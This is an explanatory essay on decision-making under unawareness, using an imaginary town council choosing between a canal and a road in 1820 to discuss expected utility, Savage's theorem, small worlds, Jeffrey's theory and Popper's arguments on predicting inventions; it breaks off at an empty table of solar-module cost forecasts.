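# Deciding under unforeseeable technological change: why expected utility needs a full list of states, and the theories for agents who lack one

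## Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when the results of their options depend on facts they do not know. In its standard method, expected utility, a person lists the ways the world might turn out, works out what each option would lead to in each case, and picks the option with the best average result, weighted by probability.

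Expected utility starts from a full list of possible states. Before a major invention arrives, most of the people whose plans it will upset have never thought of it, so their lists leave it out. Economists, logicians and philosophers use the word *unawareness* to mean lacking the concept of some possibility, as opposed to lacking information about whether it is true. Computer scientists published the first formal model of awareness in 1988, and economists followed in the 1990s.

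### A canal or a road

In 1820, the council of an imaginary town can either borrow money to dig a canal or improve the existing road. If trade in the district grows, the canal will be busy and the tolls will repay the loan. If trade stagnates, the town will have a debt and an idle canal. The improved road will be modestly useful in both cases.

The two options are *acts*. "Trade grows" and "trade stagnates" are the *states of the world* on the council's list. A state is a description of how things might be that settles what every available act would lead to, and the set of all states is the *state space*. Thoma, in a textbook chapter on decision theory, describes states as conditions outside the agent's control that matter for what the agent should do. A *consequence* is anything the agent cares about that may result from an act, such as the busy canal or the debt. Formally, an act is a rule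 that assigns a consequence to each state.

Two sets of numbers complete the picture. A *utility* measures how much the agent values a consequence, and a *probability* measures how likely the agent thinks a state is. Suppose the council's numbers are these:

| Act | Trade grows (probability 0.6) | Trade stagnates (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow for the canal | 10 | −6 | 3.6 |
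| Improve the road | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act leads to there. For the canal:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 6 − 2.4 = 3.6

At a 0.6 probability of growth, the canal's expected utility is 3.6, while the road gives 2 whatever happens, so the council borrows to dig the canal. The 0.6 doesn't have to be exact. If *p* is the probability of growth, the canal's expected utility is 16*p* − 6, which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above one half. So the council should dig as long as it thinks growth is more likely than stagnation.

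Nobody on the council has thought of railways. The council's table has a column for trade growing and another for trade not growing, which covers every possible course of trade but not everything that bears on the choice. A state has to settle what each act would lead to, and "trade grows" cannot do that if a railway might come. Trade might grow but travel by rail, leaving the town with debt and an idle canal in the column where the council wrote 10.

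Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, draw a related distinction between overlooking an outcome and overlooking an influence on it. A war either breaks out or it does not, so a forecaster can hardly leave an outcome off the list, but may never have considered many of the influences on it. The paper is concerned with influences that would change the probabilities. The railway could also change the probabilities but, worse, it makes one of the utilities wrong.

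### Risk and ambiguity

If we set the railway aside, the council might have got its 0.6 from records of many similar towns that built canals, six in ten of which saw trade grow. The council would then face *risk*, meaning that it knows the states and has a probability for each.

The merchants and the engineers might instead disagree, so that the council can say only that the chance of growth is between 0.4 and 0.7. This is *ambiguity*, where the agent's list includes every state but the agent has no single probability for each. The canal's expected utility now ranges from 0.4 to 5.2. The road's expected utility of 2 falls within that range, so the council needs another rule to choose between them.

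The term "ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 used it for situations with unknown probabilities and argued that many people avoid them. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, illustrate the idea with David Schmeidler's example of two coins. Extensive testing has shown that one coin is fair, while nobody knows anything about the other. A person might assign heads a probability of one half for both coins and still prefer to bet on the tested one. A single probability for each state leaves out whatever makes the two bets feel different.

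Economists usually trace the distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses earn profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs. His explanation depends on how people arrive at probabilities. They can calculate them for a fair die, but for house fires they have to count past cases. Either method can let a business treat a hazard as an ordinary expense. For example, a champagne maker who knows what proportion of bottles will burst adds the loss to the price. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can't calculate the probability of success, and past cases don't help much because the decision is too unlike any other. The manufacturer has only an estimate and a feeling about how good it is. Knight used "risk" for cases where the probability can be measured and "uncertainty"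 for cases where it can't, and held that profit comes from uncertainty.

Knight insisted that business people do form probabilities under uncertainty. He even thought that when someone faces a single decision in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act. For Ellsberg, by contrast, the difference shows up in individual choices. So "Knightian uncertainty", which many economists now use as another name for ambiguity, fits Knight's own view rather loosely.

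### Did Knight have missing possibilities in mind?

Scholars disagree about whether Knight's uncertainty included cases like the railway. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that it did not. On their reading, Knight accepted that people always act as if they had probabilities, and he used "uncertainty" for situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen because insured people take less care (moral hazard), or because the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy (adverse selection).

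Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, reply that a market can have both of these problems while everyone in it shares the same categories. The seller of a used car may know better than the buyer whether it is a bad one, but both know what a bad car is. They argue that Knight's uncertainty arises earlier, when people cannot classify the possible outcomes. A business person must use judgement and intuition to work out what might happen before they can ask how probable each outcome is. If Langlois and Cosgel are right, Knight was writing about something close to unawareness.

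Knight's text gives some support for this. He writes that perfect competition without profit does not require anyone to foresee particular events, provided that "all the alternative possibilities are known" and people can ascertain the probability of each. The railway violates the first of these conditions. Langlois and Cosgel also rely on Knight's remark that for estimates there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

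The second passage seems to be weaker evidence than Langlois and Cosgel take it to be. The "instances" in Knight's chapter are mostly comparable cases, such as other buildings that might burn or other factories that their owners enlarged, and he complains that a business decision has too few of them to count. Someone can lack comparable cases and still have a full list of outcomes, and the manufacturer can easily imagine that the larger factory might fail. Knight also allows that the first estimate, which they take to be a qualitative survey of what might happen, may itself be a judgement of probability.

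Knight does mention the more radical case, but only in one sentence. After listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, Knight suggests adding, "for completeness", occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgement. The railway in the invented town is an example. Knight does not build on this idea in the discussion that follows.

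Faulkner and colleagues reach a similar view of the older literature as a whole. Knight and John Maynard Keynes, the other economist usually cited on the subject, wrote mostly about which of several *imagined* outcomes would occur. Keynes's well-known examples of uncertainty include the price of copper in twenty years and the prospect of a European war. Nobody can calculate a probability for either, but it is hard to leave out a possible outcome, because the price will be some number and the war will either happen or not. A list of outcomes is more likely to be incomplete in his example of the position of private wealth-holders several decades ahead, which depends on so many things that a forecaster could easily miss some.

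### Unawareness

In *Unawareness*, the economist Burkhard Schipper (2014) defines unawareness alongside two older conditions, risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the decision-maker conceives of all the relevant contingencies and can assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker still conceives of them all but has difficulty assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, the decision-maker cannot even conceive of them all.

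A person can be in more than one of these conditions at once. The council might have excellent statistics on trade, and so face risk as far as its own table goes, while being unaware of the railway. It would not notice the omission, so it could calculate 3.6 with complete confidence. Ambiguity is different because people can feel it, as the bettor does about the untested coin, and can respond by being cautious.

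Unawareness differs from ordinary ignorance of a fact. The council does not know whether trade will grow, but it has thought of the possibility and given it a probability of 0.6. It could ask the merchants about their orders or wait a year, and then revise that probability. It cannot investigate the railway in the same way, because nobody has thought to ask about one. One of the formal models that Schipper surveys, by the economist Jing Li, represents the world as a set of yes-or-no questions, and a person's awareness as the subset of questions that the person has in mind. A council in that model can be ignorant of the answer to "Will trade grow?", but "Will there be a railway?" is not among its questions.

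Unawareness also differs from assigning a probability of zero, though these are easier to confuse because in both cases the event gets no weight in the agent's calculation. Suppose the council had discussed whether the river that feeds the canal might run dry, and had ruled it out. The dry river would then be a *null event*, a listed event to which the agent assigns probability zero. The councillors would have a view about the river, possibly a mistaken one, but they have no view about the railway because they have never considered it. Faulkner and colleagues draw the same distinction with roulette. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00 and a European wheel does not. Suppose one player knows both kinds and wrongly believes that the wheel in front of them is European, while another has never heard of the American kind. Both will be surprised if the ball lands on 00, but only the first had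 ruled it out.

Since the two players might well place the same bets, there is a fair question about whether the difference matters to anyone except a psychologist. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that it can appear in behaviour. His example concerns the sale of a firm that may face a lawsuit, and it carries over to the canal. Imagine that the lenders offer the council three long contracts, identical except for one clause about some event:

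- Under contract 1, the town bears the loss if the event happens.
- Under contract 2, the lenders bear the loss.
- Under contract 3, the lenders bear the loss, and the town pays them an extra fee if the event does *not* happen.

Suppose the event is that the river runs dry. A council that gives this probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, because it thinks the loss will never occur. It is not indifferent between 2 and 3, because it expects to pay the fee for certain. Now suppose the event is the opening of a railway, and the councillors read the clause without taking it in. They treat all three contracts as the same. No assignment of probabilities can produce this pattern. Indifference between 1 and 2 would require the railway to have probability zero, and indifference between 2 and 3 would require "no railway" to have probability zero, but the two probabilities must add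 up to one. In Schipper's framework, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when the agent's choices treat both the event and its negation as null.

The example depends on the clause going unnoticed, because a councillor who reads it and asks what a railway is has stopped being unaware. Similarly, someone who says "I give this event probability zero because I am unaware of it" has just thought about the event. Schipper, quoted by Svetlova and van Elst, calls such statements nonsensical.

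A person can, however, suspect that their list of states is incomplete. Knowing this without knowing what is missing is called *awareness of unawareness*. For example, an old councillor who remembers when nobody in the district had proposed a canal may reason that some new way of moving goods will probably appear in the next thirty years too. Schipper points out that we may know there are events we are unaware of, but we cannot know that we are unaware of a specific event, such as the arrival of railways, because identifying the event requires already having the concept.

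The popular terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002, tend to blur this case. Faulkner and colleagues define a known unknown as a gap in knowledge that the person is aware of, and an unknown unknown as one that the person is not aware of. A councillor who asks how goods will travel in 1850 has a known unknown. But if the councillor can think only of road, river and canal, the right answer is still missing. The old councillor has asked the question and also distrusts the answers. That distrust is a reason to hesitate over the loan, but it doesn't provide a utility to write in the table, because the canal's value depends on what the new thing turns out to be.

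## Why expected utility needs a complete list of states

### How a missing state reverses a choice

The town council preferred the canal to the road by 3.6 to 2, working from a table with no railway in it. To see how much the omission matters, we can add the missing column on the council's behalf. Suppose the canal has a utility of −10 if a railway comes, and the road is still worth 2. Call the probability of the railway *d*, and suppose it takes its share from the two old states in proportion, so that 0.6 becomes 0.6(1 − *d*) and 0.4 becomes 0.4(1 − *d*). The canal's expected utility is then:

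3.6(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 3.6 − 13.6*d*

The road is better once *d* exceeds 1.6/13.6, or about 0.118. Less than one chance in eight is enough to reverse the decision.

The threshold depends on which states the railway's probability is taken from. Railways are more likely where there is trade to carry, so the new state might take all its probability from "trade grows". The canal's expected utility would then be 3.6 − 20*d*, and the threshold would be 0.08. Theorists disagree about whether the old probabilities should keep their proportions when a new possibility appears.

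An act's expected utility is a sum with one term for each state. If a state is missing from the list, its term is missing from the sum for every act, and the agent assigns too much total probability to the listed states. The missing terms may differ between acts by more than the advantage the agent calculated, and the agent then ranks the acts wrongly.

Sometimes the options don't differ enough in the missing state to change the ranking. If a railway would ruin the canal and the road equally, the council's ranking would still be right. With the proportional split, the ranking reverses only if the road's advantage in the missing state, multiplied by *d*/(1 − *d*), is more than 1.6. At *d* = 0.05 that advantage would have to be more than 30, and in the example it is 12. So people can leave many unlikely states off their lists without harm. But the council can't know that an omission is harmless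 without some idea of both *d* and the road's advantage, and it has no idea of either.

### Savage's theorem

The standard theory has the same requirement as the council's crude table, but in a stricter form. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage also describes decisions in terms of states, acts and consequences, but requires each state to leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". An *event* is a set of states. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". The acts are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, to break it into a saucer for inspection, or to throw it away.

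Savage starts from preferences between acts, without assuming that people have probabilities or utilities in their heads, and lays down seven conditions on those preferences, called postulates. His *representation theorem* shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The preferences determine a single probability for each event, and they also determine the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

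The first postulate is that the person can rank any two acts, and that the rankings never run in a circle. An act here is any function from states to consequences, even one that nobody could offer, so the postulate has no definite content until someone fixes the set of states. Savage considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable, which would fit the feeling of being unable to decide, but guessed that this approach would be unproductive.

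The second postulate is a version of the *sure-thing principle*. Savage illustrates it with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. The reasoning requires the event and its complement to cover every possibility. If a third candidate could win and would tax the property heavily, the businessman's two answers do not settle whether to buy.

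Savage recognized that a person might not know what an act would lead to in a given state. The cook might be unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage's remedy is to split the two states into four, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought this obviously worked in general. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, gives a harder case, in which the cook cracks the sixth egg and finds it hollow. The cook now has neither a six-egg omelet nor five ruined eggs, so neither of the original states has occurred. Savage's remedy requires the cook to have a doubt and turn it into a further distinction, but a cook who has never imagined a hollow egg has no such doubt. Machina notes that some would say a complete list can't be guaranteed in practice.

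### Why evidence cannot fill the gap

It might seem that the council could start with an incomplete list and let experience correct it. In the standard theory people learn by *conditioning*. On learning that an event *B* has happened, they replace the probability of each event *A* with:

P(*A* given *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*)

Suppose the council's list also covers whether the river runs dry, and a survey shows that it never does. The council strikes out every state with a dry river and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again. Each new piece of evidence either removes states or leaves the list unchanged. A state with probability zero stays at zero, because dividing zero by the total still gives zero, and a state that was never on the list has no probability to revise.

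Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe Bayesian updating as shrinking the universe with every discovery, whereas in ordinary experience discoveries enlarge it. Columbus could have listed sinking, turning back and reaching India as possible results of his voyage. He could not have listed finding a new continent, and conditioning on his list would not have added it.

The list must also cover the evidence. Suppose surveyors arrive in 1825 to mark out a railway line. The council can see them at work, but "surveyors mark out a railway" is not an event in its state space, so the formula has no *B* to condition on.

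### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage knew that nobody could list every possible state, and he discussed two opposing proverbs about planning. "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, means choosing a single plan for the rest of life in light of every possible state. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means dealing with problems as they arise. Savage thought that people do this by confining their attention to a *small world*, simple enough for them to follow the first proverb within it. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, cites the picnic and the chess game in defending the axioms as a method for small worlds only.

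In Savage's definition, a small world ignores some distinctions between states but does not drop any states. In a world that consists of one brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state. In a world of a dozen eggs, the same words cover 2,048 states, because each of the other eleven may be good or rotten. By this definition, the council's "trade grows" covers every way in which trade might grow, including those with railways, so the utility of 10 has to be an average over all of them.

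Savage accepted that a consequence in a small world is an uncertain prospect in the *grand world*, which includes everything that matters to the person. In his example, Jones chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, even though the car seems like a definite prize.

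This raises the question of when a small world gives the right answers, and Savage worked out a condition. The average difference in value between any two of the small world's consequences has to be the same in every small-world state. If it isn't, the person's choices can satisfy all seven postulates and still point to the wrong probabilities. For example, suppose the councillors think growth has a probability of 0.6, and somebody tries to discover this by offering them bets with a prize of £100. The prize adds 2 units of utility if trade grows, because the shops are full, and 1 unit if trade stagnates. The councillors' choices among the bets will then fit a probability of growth of:

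(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75

The choices are consistent, so the error can't be detected from them. Savage was confident that his condition held for lotteries, where the numbers drawn affect the winner's life only through the prizes, but in general he could find no way to check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but called the difficulty "ground for caution".

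Small worlds seem good enough for decisions about omelets and lotteries, since long experience suggests that what the cook or the gambler leaves out rarely matters. The case for using one is much weaker for the canal, because the figure of 10 is a proper average only if somebody has included railways among the ways that trade might grow, and nobody has. Savage could give no rule for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience, but the council has experience of roads and rivers, not railways.

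### Building states from acts and consequences

Savage takes the set of states as given, but it is possible to construct it. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, starts from a set of acts and a set of consequences, and defines a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every act. If the council's acts are the canal and the road, and its consequences are that the town prospers or struggles, there are four states:

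| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig the canal | Prospers | Prospers | Struggles | Struggles |
| Improve the road | Prospers | Struggles | Prospers | Struggles |

The number of states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence gives 3² = 9, adding a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, and adding both gives 3³ = 27. Ten acts and ten consequences give 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

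The construction offers the best support for the view that one can always build a state space fine enough to include everything. The council does not have to think of causes. State 3 covers whatever would spoil the canal and spare the road, including a railway, which nobody on the council has heard of. But the list is complete only relative to the acts and consequences used to build it. The railway might leave the town with a worse debt than the council imagined, or make it possible to buy railway shares, and the table includes neither. Karni shows that a new act splits each old state into several, while a new consequence adds states outside the old space. Even when the railway falls under state 3, the council has to give that state a probability, which it will base on what it knows about trade.

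The construction also creates many acts. Savage's first postulate requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. Four states and two consequences give 2⁴ = 16 such functions, while 27 states and three consequences give 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion.

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, goes through the sixteen acts for a person who can own a firm or not, where either choice may yield $100 or nothing. Only four make sense. Two are the original options, and two are contracts under which the person owns the firm in some states and not in others. Each of the other twelve has a consequence in some state that neither option could produce there. One, for instance, pays $100 in the state where both options yield nothing. These twelve include all the *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. This is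 awkward because Savage uses constant acts to define what it means to prefer one consequence to another.

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised a related difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage, which Karni discusses. In his example, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation. Whether she lives is both the state of the world and the consequence he cares about most. A constant act would have to give him a living wife even in the state in which she dies. Savage replied that he could contemplate such an act, just as he would not mind being hanged if it did not harm his health or reputation, but he admitted that the difficulty was serious.

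Economists value Savage's theorem partly because it seems to recover people's beliefs from their choices alone. If nobody can offer people most of the acts as real choices, nobody can observe most of the ranking from which the theorem derives the probabilities. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, add that the person never finds out which state was true. A state specifies what every act would have led to, but the person performs only one of them. If the town digs the canal, it will never know how it would have done with the road.

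Karni's defence is that many of the extra acts are real, since people bet on horse races and insure their houses against hurricanes. For the rest, one can ask people what they would choose, a method Savage thought just right for a theory of how people ought to decide. This defence is reasonable for events that everybody can name, but anyone offering the council a bet on the railway would first have to tell it about railways.

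An observer can also go wrong by using a shorter list of states than the person choosing. Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than green, but on "green or blue" rather than "red or blue". This violates the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is blue. Schipper shows that adding one state can remove the violation. Suppose the person thinks there are 30 balls of each colour and suspects there is also a brown one, on which the two popular bets would pay. If a win pays $100, the expected winnings are about $34 for red against $33 for green, and $67 for "green or blue" against $66 for "red or blue", so the same choices fit expected utility.

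### Jeffrey's alternative

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility that needs neither Savage's states nor his invented acts. The agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "the town digs a canal" and "trade grows". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. If *D* stands for digging and *G* for growth:

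Des(*D*) = P(*G* given *D*) × Des(*D* and *G*) + P(not *G* given *D*) × Des(*D* and not *G*)

"Trade grows" no longer has to determine what digging would lead to. The council can divide the possibilities finely or coarsely and, if its attitudes are coherent, get the same answer, which is an advantage over Savage's theory. No one has to imagine a living wife in a state where she has died, either.

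The railway is still a problem, because Des(*D* and *G*) is an average over the ways in which the town might dig and trade might grow. If *r* is the probability of a railway given digging and growth, Des(*D* and *G*) should be 10(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 10 − 20*r*, and the road is better once *r* exceeds about 0.133. A council with no proposition about railways will use 10 instead. So Jeffrey's agent doesn't need a list of states, but still needs all the relevant propositions.

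The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a separate representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and in one respect it requires an even richer list. The propositions must be *atomless*, meaning that the agent can divide each possibility into finer ones without end. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that this makes the domain infinite, and that even then the agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function.

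Jeffrey also demanded less completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rational people must have a preference between every two options. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that a person's preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that the gaps could be filled without contradiction. The council's preference for the canal meets this requirement, but so would a preference for the road, because the railway can be added coherently in ways that favour either one. The council therefore counts as rational under the weaker requirement, but can't use it to decide what to build.

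### The dispute over large worlds

Gilboa (2011), in *Problems in Decision Theory*, separates two ideas that are both called "Bayesian". One is that people should revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule, which follows from the formula for conditioning. The other is that people can and should assign a probability to everything they are uncertain about, a view more dominant in economics than in any other field. Gilboa and his co-authors find a further assumption in Savage's model, that the states represent all the uncertainty there is. They think this assumption is undemanding by itself, because one can always imagine a state space that settles every question of interest. It becomes very demanding when the agent must also rank every act on that space.

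Gilboa and colleagues' main complaint about the Bayesian approach is that a person without evidence can only choose probabilities arbitrarily. A Bayesian who sees a notice for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", and knows neither word, must still give a probability that all cydophines are abordites. Choosing one half because it looks neutral raises the question of whether semi-cydophines, if they exist, are also abordites with probability one half. Gilboa and colleagues see no inconsistency in choosing a number, but they think it irrational to pick one arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability. They say the same of a health official who must decide on a vaccine that will save some babies and kill others, in unknown proportions. They would sometimes give up completeness and fall back on a default, or give up the sure-thing principle and choose with the worst case in mind. They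 admit that both options have drawbacks, and that there may be no perfectly rational choice.

Consistency also does not protect anyone from absurd beliefs. *Rationality of Belief* describes a student who is certain of being a supremely gifted economist. The student fails the preliminary exams, applies Bayes's rule and concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognize the gift. The student may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

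These objections are mostly about ambiguity. The official lacks probabilities for results that are already on the list. Even after giving up either axiom, the official would still have no term for an unlisted result. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, is closer to the railway case. On Binmore's account, people have to work to reach a consistent set of probabilities. They imagine every piece of evidence they might receive, ask what they would then believe, and adjust the answers until they fit together. After that, Bayes's rule is only book-keeping that saves them from remembering each answer.

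Someone who had finished this work would never face a surprise that required new thinking. Binmore argues that nobody can finish it in a large world, and that in science "we cannot even guess what future state spaces may be thought reasonable". Newton, for example, could not have been expected to consider whether a photon might be in two places at once. When such an unforeseen possibility turns up, people need to think again, and Binmore sees no reason why their new beliefs should follow from the old ones by Bayes's rule. He compares economists who apply the rule everywhere to people who use Euclid's geometry for very large triangles on the earth's surface.

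Binmore attributes the restriction to small worlds to Savage himself, which goes a little further than Savage's text. Savage called planning a whole life ridiculous because nobody could carry out the task, but in the same passage he kept "look before you leap" as the proper subject of his theory. He did not say that consistency is the wrong standard for a large world. A Bayesian can agree that the task is impossible and still treat the full theory as an ideal for people to approach as best they can.

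Savage compared his postulates to logic, and said he would use them mainly to police his own decisions for consistency. Nobody can work out everything that follows from their beliefs, but few people consider this an objection to logic. A Bayesian can add that the official has to decide about the vaccine either way, and that an admittedly rough probability at least makes the reasons for the decision explicit. Some critics partly agree. Gilboa expects the Bayesian model to remain, with good reason, the favourite benchmark in economics, and Binmore would keep it as a modelling tool while denying that it is the only rational way to decide.

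This answers the complaint about arbitrary probabilities better than it answers the problem of missing states. A person who finds a contradiction in their preferences can repair it. But the council's preference for the canal involves no contradiction, so the council could check its reasoning against all seven postulates and still not discover that it had left out the railway.

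## Why future inventions are hard to list in advance

The council could have asked what people were likely to invent before the town repaid the loan, instead of checking its preferences. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science cannot answer such questions.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws of history and to predict its next stages from them. Marxism was his main example. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history*, a blog essay, quotes the argument from Popper's preface. Its core has three steps:

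1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny in general, but it matters more for longer forecasts. No discovery in the next five minutes will affect Savage's omelet, but thirty years of discoveries could affect a thirty-year loan. Popper claimed to rule out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might influence the result, and he had no objection to economists predicting what would follow under stated conditions. The council could still predict that coal will get cheaper if the canal opens and nothing better comes along.

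Popper defends the second premise by arguing that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

Popper claims that nobody can know future knowledge now. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition, because Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later and do not know now. The essay compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The students may know every answer, and likewise Popper's reasoning does not establish that the future holds any knowledge we lack. The essay's author still thinks this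 likely, since earlier generations failed to anticipate so much.

The objection seems right, but it makes very little difference to a decision-maker. The council doesn't need a proof to suspect, as the old councillor did, that its list is incomplete.

Popper accepted that his short argument was not a proof, and offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982). That proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) describes the proof's target as *complete* prediction of the growth of knowledge from within the world. Both descriptions leave room for partial or probabilistic forecasts, and expected utility requires only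 probabilistic ones.

### Inventing the wheel by describing it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed an example of Popper's into a sharper argument. One person in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Another asks what a wheel is, and the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. Predicting the invention requires such a description, and MacIntyre holds that giving it amounts to inventing the wheel, so the invention no longer lies in the future.

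MacIntyre limits the argument to *radically* new concepts, which excludes new combinations of old ones, such as the flying machine, which anyone who knows about birds and machines can imagine. He also limits it to predictions made on rational grounds. Jules Verne wrote about submarines before engineers could build good ones, but MacIntyre counts this as foretelling, not rational prediction.

The first limit means that the argument doesn't apply to the railway. By 1820, horses had been pulling wagons along rails at British collieries for generations, and a few steam locomotives were already at work there. A councillor who had visited a colliery could have come up with the idea. Popper and MacIntyre were writing about what a whole society can foresee, but a list of states belongs to a particular agent. In ten years the council may learn something that an engineer in the next county already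 knows.

New combinations are still hard to list because there are so many of them. A thousand known devices and materials can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, nearly all of them useless. Most of the work is picking out the right combination, which is easy to describe once somebody has found it.

The second limit matters less for listing states than for forecasting, because a possibility can go on the list without any grounds for expecting it. A naval planner could have listed submarines after reading Verne's novels. In the wheel argument, the person who described the wheel failed to predict its invention, but can now include the wheel in the list of states.

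MacIntyre also argues from a result by the logician Alonzo Church, who showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it is provable. MacIntyre concludes that no computer program could ever predict which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because the program would need to identify only some of the formulas. Church's result doesn't rule out procedures that work for some formulas, or forecasts that are usually right. Like Popper's proof, it can at most rule out a method that never fails.

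### Foreseeing an invention in outline

People often foresee what an invention will do before anyone knows how to make it. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. In the case of the atomic bomb, different people supplied different parts of the idea over almost thirty years.

In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells knew that radioactive elements give off energy slowly and imagined that scientists would learn to release it faster. He got the mechanism wrong, and his bombs explode for days. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. The following year he thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron striking an atom releases more neutrons, which strike other atoms, but he did not know which element would work. Physicists discovered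 the fission of uranium at the end of 1938. As Karni and Vierø recount, Szilard and Enrico Fermi then found that uranium multiplies neutrons, and Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942.

A government in 1914 could therefore have listed the state "a single aircraft can destroy a city". That description is detailed enough to raise doubts about putting every arsenal in the capital, but not to show that uranium is worth buying. Wells's success is also poor evidence of how often such predictions come true, because people remember the novelists who were right.

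The council could do something similar by adding the state "somebody finds a cheaper way to move goods", which names no mechanism. But an outline like this can be detailed enough to value some acts and not others. This one is too vague to value the canal, which would gain if the cheaper way were a better barge. The council would have to write "a cheaper way to move goods that does not use the canal". That settles the canal's prospects fairly well, but not the road's, because steam carriages running on ordinary roads would make the improved road much more valuable, while a railway would not.

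### Forecasting costs

Forecasts can be much more precise for technologies already on the market. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested a simple forecasting method on historical costs. They collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead from successive past dates, using only the six years of data before each date. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

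The method assumes that a technology's cost changes by a steady percentage each year, plus a random shock that later years do not undo. The forecast extends the average recent change. It can go wrong because the shocks add up, and because a few years of data may give a misleading average. If the shocks are independent of one another, the expected squared error grows with the number of years ahead, *t*, in proportion to:

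*t* + *t*²/*m*

Here *m* is the number of yearly changes used in the estimate. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With *m* = 5, the sum is 1.2 at one year, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it grows about ninefold between one year and twenty. The actual errors grew at about this rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the theory predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the actual errors by allowing part of each year's shock to carry over into the next.

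They then applied the adjusted method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year. Their formula gives these forecasts, with ranges that should contain the true price about two times in three:

| Year | Central forecast ($ per watt) | Range ($ per watt) |
|---|---|---|
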